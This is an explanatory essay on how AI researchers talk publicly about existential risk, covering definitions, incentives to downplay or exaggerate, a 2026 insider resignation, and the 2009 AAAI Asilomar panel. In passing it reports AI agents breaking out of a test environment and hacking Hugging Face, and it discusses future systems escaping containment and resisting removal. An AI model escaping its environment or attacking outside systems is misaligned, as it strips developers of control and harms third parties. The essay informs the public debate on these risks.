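# How AI researchers speak in public about existential risk, and whether playing it down misleads people

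## What the dispute is about

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could one day kill everyone or leave humanity permanently powerless, and about how to discuss that possibility with people outside the field. In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers convened by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, thought the public dwelt too much on extreme outcomes. Its co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that one subgroup proposed responding by telling people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

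Seventeen years later, employees of AI companies told the public nearly the opposite. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, posted on X that those who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported both posts the next morning in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

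AI had changed in between, so it doesn't follow that one of these groups misinformed the public. In 2009, Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI scientists openly found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", and researchers can honestly change their minds as the evidence changes. In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urged governments in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to prepare for a sudden acceleration of AI, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction. Horvitz was one of the 22 authors. He signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

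Coxon's post is about more than a change of opinion. He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, the public has been getting a softened account of what insiders think, whereas critics of the warnings believe the account has been exaggerated.

Public warnings predate the AAAI panel. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. The panel, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, was far calmer. Concern grew in 2014 and 2015, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was widely read, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk spoke of AI as a threat to humanity, and many AI researchers signed an open letter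 calling for work on keeping AI safe and beneficial. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined leading scientists in declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Coxon resigned in September. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development and President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", as Khaleej Times' *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026) reported.

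### The terms

The usual definition of "existential risk" comes from Bostrom (2002), *Existential Risks*, which sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether the victims can recover. A recession in one country is local and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In the AI debate, this amounts to the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

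People can therefore survive an existential catastrophe. Speakers in 2026 often described the risk this broadly. Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Bilal Chughtai, a former engineer at Google DeepMind, of "the permanent disempowerment or death of humanity". A reader who takes either to mean only "everyone dies" has understood it too narrowly. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory* on the idea of existential risk, criticises Bostrom's definition as still too narrow. It faults him for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", because his definition leaves out worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering but stop short of ending humanity's prospects.

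An outcome can be a risk even if it is unlikely. Bostrom counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since ruled that out, but on his account a risk exists if the best estimate available at the time leaves some chance of disaster. Two researchers can therefore agree that AI poses an existential risk while one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a hundred thousand. Much of the dispute about public language comes from statements that leave out this number.

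The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine cleverer than any person "could design even better machines" and leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this idea assumes the design step can repeat.

Chan and colleagues work the idea out as a loop. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research, which has the effect of enlarging the research workforce. The larger workforce builds better systems, and those systems enlarge it again. Once AI does all of the research, the fate of the loop turns on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort:

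- If *r* is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress keeps its pace.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Estimates for three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. But computing power or training data may run short, some tasks may resist automation, and training a large model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. The 2009 panel had also discussed the idea and was sceptical, although some members wanted a sharper definition and research into how likely such a process was.

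Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". The difference matters for events such as the Hugging Face hack, which Chan and colleagues use to illustrate AI systems escaping containment. They reserve the worse case for future systems that might keep operating outside their developers' infrastructure and resist removal, and they treat extinction as the most extreme outcome that could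 follow. A researcher can doubt each of these steps separately, and can expect AI research to speed up sharply while still thinking that people will stay in charge.

Near-term harms are those that AI causes now or will cause soon, such as fraud, bias, job loss and misuse by criminals. The AAAI panel assigned a subgroup to them. Its members worried that criminals and hostile governments might build AI into computer viruses, which to their knowledge nobody had yet done, and advised working on defences in advance.

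"Long-term risk" is the older label for risks from AI far more capable than today's, and the AAAI panel had "long-term" in its name. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that the label combines four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Confusing these questions has weakened real arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that superhuman AI was not close, and treated this as evidence against Bostrom's claim that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close.

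By 2026 some researchers also rejected the timing implied by the label "long-term". Marks wrote that extinction, or something as bad, "could happen in the next few years". Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Others still think that the danger is remote or too speculative to work on; Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Calling the risk "long-term" assumes without argument that Ng is right about the timing, while "existential" describes the outcome without implying a date.

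### From a private belief to a public impression

A researcher's belief about existential risk can pass through five stages before it reaches the public as an impression. It starts as a private belief, which may be a probability or only a worry. The researcher then shares some of it in a public statement. A panel, survey or joint letter may combine many people's statements into a collective summary. Journalists turn the statement or summary into a news story, and readers form an impression from it. Some messages skip stages. Coxon's posts, for example, didn't go through a collective summary, and many people read them directly on X.

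Outsiders can check very little about the first stage. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that developers know what safety problems arose in training and how models performed in internal tests, and that much of this never becomes public. The companies also have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. An insider's alarm may or may not rest on evidence that nobody else has seen, and VandeHei and Allen told their readers that such warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Reports about colleagues are also hard to check. Coxon's account of private fears is second-hand, and Marks's remark that senior employees tend to be more concerned is his own observation, for which he gave no count.

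Researchers often leave out the probability when they state their beliefs about existential risk in public. Hubinger is unusual in having given both a probability and a time period. Christiano's phrase "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 40%.

Collective summaries leave out more, since everyone has to be able to agree to them. The 2023 statement is a single sentence with no probability, date or description of how the harm would come about. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely but worth some effort to prevent could sign it alongside someone who expected it. The organisers kept it short because, according to their preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks", and they wanted to make that easier. The statement showed that many prominent people took the risk seriously,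 but not how seriously each of them took it.

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, which leaves a chance of up to 90% that it does not. The headline on VandeHei and Allen's story, "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans", was accurate but gave no number. Further down, they added that nobody was describing AI as an imminent threat. It is hard to say what readers made of this. Ghaffary reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views, but a view count doesn't measure what people believed.

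### Two opposite charges

Downplaying a risk means giving it less weight in public than the speaker's own beliefs or evidence warrant. In practice, people use the word for three quite different situations.

One way to play down the risk is to say less than one believes. A researcher who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, but tells a reporter that there are "some interesting questions for future work", has concealed her opinion without saying anything false. Coxon accuses senior people in the industry of doing this.

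"Downplaying" can also refer to a sincerely held low estimate of the risk. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that "the situation is still controllable, and it can be managed", in a story that Gulf News carried. If he believes this, he has reported his belief accurately. He may be wrong, and may have given some of the evidence too little weight, but a critic who calls this downplaying is disputing his estimate and has no grounds for questioning his honesty.

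The word is also used for a summary of a group's views that leaves out the minority. Suppose most members of a panel consider a catastrophe nearly impossible and a few consider it a serious prospect. "The panel thought it unlikely" describes the majority accurately but omits the few. Nobody has lied, and every member may have spoken candidly. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and did not say how many panelists dissented, if any did.

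Only a researcher who publicly describes the risk as lower than she believes it is is being insincere. The three accusations need different proof. Proving insincerity requires knowing what the same person said in private at about the same time. Proving that a low estimate is mistaken requires an argument about AI itself. Proving that a group's summary leaves out a minority view requires knowing the members' individual views.

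The opposite charge is exaggeration, which means giving a risk more weight in public than the speaker's beliefs or evidence warrant. The same distinctions apply. An executive might talk of extinction to impress investors while privately finding the idea far-fetched. A researcher might sincerely believe an estimate that the evidence doesn't support. A joint letter or news story might leave out people who doubt the risk.

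Critics of the warnings have made a substantial case. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public soon, and describing their products as powerful enough to end the world makes the companies sound worth investing in. Strict regulation might suit companies that already dominate the market. Abbass calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific", and Hubinger's post, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, gives a figure without showing how it was derived. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the predictions "irresponsible" and "not grounded on science", though his company earns its money from the expansion that a slowdown would curb. Others object that the warnings draw attention away from problems such as job losses and machines that discriminate against minorities. Even Stuart Russell, who takes the extinction risk very seriously, told AFP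 that existential fears do not concern current systems and that he thinks human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two.

The people who give the warnings respond mainly by saying they are sincere. Coxon wrote that his was "not a marketing stunt", and he had left Anthropic, the company whose shares such a stunt would help. Welch (2026), in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, also quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly", which would be an unlikely way to promote them. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also denied that their warnings were marketing, in video testimonies that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. One of them, Neel Nanda of DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads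 to human extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high".

This evidence weakens the marketing explanation for researchers who resign or criticise their employers by name. The evidence is weaker for chief executives, who have more to gain. It has no bearing on whether 10% is near the right number, since a sincere person can still be far too alarmed or far too calm.

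## Why researchers' public statements can differ from what they believe

A researcher who thinks AI could end humanity has to decide whether to say so in public, and how plainly. Her decision depends partly on who might ridicule her, who employs her and what she hopes to achieve. Most of these pressures lead her to understate her beliefs, but some have the opposite effect.

### Reasons to say less, and reasons to say more

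Some researchers keep quiet for fear of ridicule. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, said people had long avoided the subject in public because they "were very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Leahy campaigns on the issue and was describing other people's motives, so his remark alone is weak evidence. Still, when the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the warnings of September 2026, some replied "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report. Researchers who expect that reaction from their peers have a reason to choose milder words.

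The stigma may have weakened. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about attitudes in Silicon Valley, writes that technical work on AI safety now seems less likely to be seen as low-status, partly because famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. In a team where most people are worried, fear of ridicule could instead discourage sceptics from voicing their doubts.

AI researchers also have their field's reputation to protect. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British funding for it shrank sharply. Researchers who remember such episodes may avoid all dramatic claims, including warnings. Some past warnings also look overstated now. Sara Hooker, a former Google researcher who co-founded the AI company Adaption, recalls in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk* that Sam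 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Many stronger models have come out since, and she now describes GPT-2 as "a quaint memory".

Researchers who worry about their field's reputation have a reason to play down existential risk, but a researcher can also honestly lower her estimate because of past false alarms. The alarm over GPT-2 is a weak precedent for warnings about extinction, however, because OpenAI's main worry in 2019 was that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. The AAAI panelists who proposed reassuring the public in 2009 may have wanted to protect the field's reputation, but they may equally have believed that the reassurance was justified.

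Many scientists prefer problems they can make progress on. Rishub Jain worked at DeepMind for seven years and in 2026 founded a safety research company, Sampura Research. According to Mesazhi, he told the BBC that experts take a more nuanced view than the public debate suggests, and he pointed to concrete risks such as users and hackers getting around a model's safeguards. An engineer can reproduce such a failure, fix it and test the fix, but nobody can yet test a system far more capable than today's. A researcher who prefers problems she can make progress on will talk about extinction less often than her beliefs alone would lead her to. Her listeners can't tell whether she focuses on safeguards because she thinks extinction is unlikely or because she knows how to fix them.

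The same preference inclines people who work on preventing a catastrophe to exaggerate the danger. Hubinger works on alignment, and Marks works on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Their work matters more if the danger is large, but they may also have chosen it because they already thought the danger was large.

Employers also give researchers reasons to be cautious. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, quoted by Digital Trends, that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They added that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company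 dropped the condition after journalists exposed it.

Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 is a milder case. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. That week he said that developers should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", as Fortune (2023) reported. By his own account, Google had not silenced him, but he had been weighing his words for the company's sake. He had also recently come to believe that AI might surpass people sooner than he had thought, so he had kept quiet earlier partly because he was less worried.

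Loyalty has a different effect at a company that cites the danger of AI as its reason to exist. Marks wrote that developers carry on despite the risk partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are competing with less responsible rivals, according to ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026). Someone who joined Anthropic for the second reason would find it awkward to conclude either that the danger was small or that the company was making it worse.

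Commercial and political interests can favour either downplaying or exaggerating the risk. The biggest AI companies "want less regulation around the world", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, and reassuring statements about AI help them get it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told CBS News that there was a "0%" chance of AI ending humanity by 2030. He may well believe this, since Forbes BiH's *Umjetna inteligencija neće nas sve ubiti*, which reports the interview, notes that he has dismissed such fears since 2023.

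Altman's record is more revealing because he has spoken about the same risk to different audiences. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted this to him and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs and didn't correct Blumenthal's interpretation. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement.

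By contrast, critics see warnings of existential risk as marketing. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. Campaigners and politicians can also gain from alarm. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the public of his planned bill to ban superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and pause AI development.

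### How silence sustains itself

Suppose many researchers are worried, and each would say so if enough others did. Each hears no one else speak up, assumes her colleagues are calm, and stays quiet, which reassures the others. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this kind of situation using the example of a crowd that may or may not riot. His reasoning also applies to researchers. The numbers below are for a hypothetical company.

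Ten researchers share the same private fear. Each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must speak before she will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the researcher with threshold 1 to speak. Two speakers are enough for the researcher with threshold 2, and this continues until all ten have spoken.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine stay the same, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and nobody's fear has changed. An outsider who judged by public statements would think that the first group was panicking and that only one unusual member of the second group was worried.

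The second group's silence would end if just one of the two researchers with threshold 2 spoke early. The other would follow, making three, and the rest would then join one at a time. A joint statement can end the silence without anyone having to speak early. An organiser could collect names privately and promise to publish only if all ten signed. Each signatory would then appear beside nine others, which is enough even for the researcher with threshold 9.

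The Center for AI Safety had a similar purpose in organising the 2023 extinction statement. It wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously, so that each person would know the others were worried and know that the others knew it too. The organisers published hundreds of names together, including Hinton's, so a researcher who had feared looking foolish could now point to eminent people who had said the same. But because the statement gave no probability, someone who privately put the risk at 30% still couldn't tell whether the others would find that figure shocking.

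A researcher's threshold for speaking depends on more than conviction. Once many colleagues have spoken, someone with only a faint worry may join in, perhaps in stronger words than she would have chosen alone. Similarly, a researcher who finds talk of extinction far-fetched, but works at a company whose leaders take it seriously, may say nothing until another sceptic speaks. Counting the people who speak can therefore overstate private fear as well as understate it.

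### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician by training, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on 8 September. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and suggested that the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also accused senior people of softening their words.

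He also distinguished between his two employers, writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood them well but felt they had to win the race. This qualifies his broader claim that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone. If many at OpenAI have not taken in the danger, they are not concealing a fear of it.

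Coxon's original posts said only that AI "could" kill everyone. In interviews over the following days, he was sometimes more cautious than that and sometimes less. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* collects several of these interviews. He told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", because current models are not clever enough to outwit people on that scale. He told the Wall Street Journal that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told *WIRED* that his colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He told the BBC that failing to slow development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

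Hubinger's reply was more exact. Besides giving his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, he wrote that current models pose no threat of extinction and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks wrote that senior employees tended to be the most concerned. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) shows that he headed his posts with a note that he was writing in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic.

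Others soon joined them. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to "slow down". Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". Paul Christiano, who once led safety work at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that most people could die, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Christiano had already described in a 2023 interview how AI systems might kill everyone after society had come to depend on them, so he had not been hiding his opinion. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he had since come to think it could happen very soon.

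Some Anthropic employees were pleased. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote in a group chat. "It's just public-facing now." Another wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. The New York Times saw the chat, according to Isaac and Conger's *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. Their story, as carried by The Irish Times, also draws on a dozen employees at several AI companies. Nine people said staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had gathered after the July attack on Hugging Face to discuss what to do. Six said workers were now urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

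The companies' first official statements were much calmer. Anthropic said it built "models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Within days the chief executives went further. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, according to two people at the meeting. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it makes models more capable. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

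Amodei and Altman had long acknowledged a serious danger in public, so this is hard to read as a confession. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* notes that Amodei had already put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25%. Altman had written in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". Neither phrase is an explicit warning that everyone might die. Their new statements were mostly about speed, and the two men still differed from Coxon on the remedy, since Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

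### Old fears or new ones

Two explanations fit the outpouring of September 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they already held once they see others doing so, as in the threshold example. The other explanation is that researchers spoke up because they had become more frightened, in which case their earlier, milder statements may have been candid.

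There is evidence of both long-held and new fears in the September statements. The employee who wrote "what we've all been saying" had evidently held the view for some time, and Leahy spoke of a "dam break". But Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, described a new doubt hours before Coxon posted, so he can't have been following Coxon's lead. Clark wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Coxon himself said that his fear had built up gradually and that incidents such as the Hugging Face hack had sharpened it. VandeHei and Allen, who had spoken with dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI over several months, found them "increasingly spooked". Private fear seems to have grown during 2026, and some of it then became public very quickly. Nobody has measured how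 much of the fear expressed in September was old and how much was new.

The reach of Coxon's posts is weak evidence of how much had been hidden. By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. When the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint, his post got about 6 million. paddo thinks the difference was that this time people still working at the companies confirmed the claim in replies. Fortune (2026) points to public opinion, which had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026. The Wall Street Journal also helped by publishing an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted. Whether a cascade happens can also depend on one more person speaking up, as with the ten researchers, so a small change can produce a large reaction.

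### The people who were not frightened

The BBC's reporting is the main evidence against taking Coxon's colleagues as typical. Mesazhi describes several current and former workers at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubted that AI could develop to the point of causing mass death. They argued that claims of extinction rest on very hypothetical scenarios without concrete proof. A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon there found the new fear exaggerated because it came with so little detail and evidence. For example, Coxon had spoken of AI agents making and using biological weapons without explaining how they would do it. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

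Jain said some of the mockery came from familiarity, because people had talked about the idea for years and AI workers "did not wake up last week" thinking that AI would kill everyone. He confirms Coxon's claim that the fear was common talk in the industry, but if people had discussed it for years, it was hardly a secret.

Prominent researchers also rejected the warnings under their own names. Hooker said that extinction "isn't a credible risk" and asked why the debate had focused on one future event instead of the evidence. She also asked why leaders such as Altman and Amodei don't act on their fears in the companies they control. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, flatly rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone within three years, according to Forbes BiH. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, objected to the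 phrase "gambling with our lives" and asked for a wider range of experts in the debate. OpenAI's agents had attacked his company two months earlier, so he is very unlikely to have overlooked the incident that frightened many others.

These sceptics disprove Coxon's claim if it means that everyone who builds AI thinks it could kill us all, but not if it means that many do. The workers the BBC describes came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind, while the most direct evidence of private fear comes from Anthropic. Both reports can be accurate if opinion differs between companies, as Coxon said it did between his two employers. The sceptics also have interests at stake. Hooker and Delangue run AI companies, which strict rules or a halt in development could hurt.

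### What insiders' testimony can establish

Insiders who speak up can show that some people at the leading companies sincerely fear extinction. Hubinger and Marks expressed that fear under their own names while still employed, and Coxon gave up money to voice his. He told Axios that he left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

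Public statements can't establish how many researchers fear that AI could kill everyone, because the people who speak up have selected themselves. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gathered nine experts who had given this warning. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 researchers, nine might give it because 900 were frightened and only 1% of them dared to say so, or because only nine were frightened and all of them spoke. The BBC's sceptics and the dozen employees who talked to The New York Times also selected themselves, or reporters selected them, so comparing these groups doesn't reveal what proportion of researchers are afraid.

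Marks's remark about seniority has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show by itself why senior staff are more worried. They may know more, which would give outsiders a reason to worry too. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that stresses safety, and people who shared their fears may have joined early and risen since. Senior staff would then be more worried even if they had seen nothing that junior staff hadn't. The pattern also may not hold outside Anthropic.

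Coxon's most serious charge, that senior people soften their words in public, is the hardest to support with testimony. He named no executive and quoted no private conversation in which one contradicted a public statement. He also had limited experience at Anthropic. He said he had worked there for four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined only in July. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He spent longer at OpenAI, but he said many people there had not grasped the stakes.

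The group chat is better evidence, since its members were writing to one another and not to the press. It shows that at least some of Anthropic's staff had been saying privately what Coxon then said in public. But "we all" may mean only the people in that chat, who may have gathered there because they were worried. The chat also doesn't show what those employees had previously told journalists, if anything. Hinton's account of why he left Google is stronger evidence about restraint, because he was explaining his own, but he speaks only for himself.

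An anonymous survey at each company could test whether employees play down existential risk in public. Every employee would estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe within a stated period, give their seniority, and say whether they had ever given a lower figure in public than the one they believed. Coxon and Marks cited no such survey when they described what their colleagues think.

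## The 2009 Asilomar panel: members' views, the report and the headlines

The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009 is unusually well documented. Its chairs published a collective summary, reporters wrote about the meeting, and several members gave their own opinions elsewhere. Readers can compare these sources to check, at least in part, how much of what the members thought reached the public.

### Who met, and why at Asilomar

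Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, commissioned the study while president of AAAI and led it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Two panel members, Grosz and Stone, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that he intended "a largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". But he also told John Markoff, for The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that AAAI would sooner or later have had to make "some sort of statement or assessment" because people were growing concerned about intelligent machines.

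The panel's charge, which AAAI still publishes alongside the report by Horvitz and Selman, was to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The charge cited I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and the work of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. Vinge had popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines smarter than people would change the world so fast that the human era would end.

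AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including the chairs, and names 19 of them in a group photograph from the meeting. Most were prominent academic computer scientists. Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later argued publicly against fears of superhuman AI, were members. Vinge was not a member. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out that the panel included no one from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act morally. They worked in that field and found the omission interesting.

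The members split into three subgroups. David McAllester, who headed the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, chaired the subgroup on the pace of AI, public concerns about it and human control. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered disruptive advances and came to focus on the short term, and David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions. After months of discussion by phone and email, the members met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009.

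Horvitz and Selman wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with a 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, the new ability to move genetic material between organisms. The biologists had already halted some experiments for fear of biological hazards, and the meeting produced guidelines for continuing the research. The AI researchers also wanted to be socially responsible, and they hoped to write something equally crisp and easy for the public to digest.

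But the chairs added that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced an urgent problem, with a sudden new power and a moratorium in force, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

### The first news stories

Outsiders first heard about the discussions on 15 July 2009, at an hour-long session of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* lists six members who presented highlights, including Tambe and Waltz but not McAllester, whose subgroup had dealt with loss of control.

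Markoff's story appeared on 25 July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". It began with a robot that could find an electrical outlet and recharge itself, computer viruses that no one could stop, and drones that were close to being able to kill without a human operator. The caption under a photograph of the robot read "Servant now, master later?" Markoff then described scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control.

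The New York Times went on to report that the scientists mostly had other worries. They "generally discounted the possibility of highly centralized superintelligences" and agreed that a machine like Hal, the murderous computer in the film *2001*, was a long way off. They were more concerned that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people, or mine smartphones for personal information. They expected machines to destroy a widening range of jobs, and agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

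Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University came closest to the headline. Before the meeting, he thought that Bill Joy's warnings and the hopes of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expected smarter machines to bring long life and wealth, were both badly mistaken. The meeting made him want to be more outspoken, but the subject he singled out was the vast amount of data collected about people's personal lives.

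The panel's charge covered the singularity, so it would be unfair to say that Markoff added it to a meeting about something else. He also seems to have got the history of the idea from Horvitz. In *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009), a blogger guessed that Markoff had found I. J. Good in Wikipedia. A commenter, whom the blogger took to be Markoff, replied that he had learned about Good in his interview with Horvitz.

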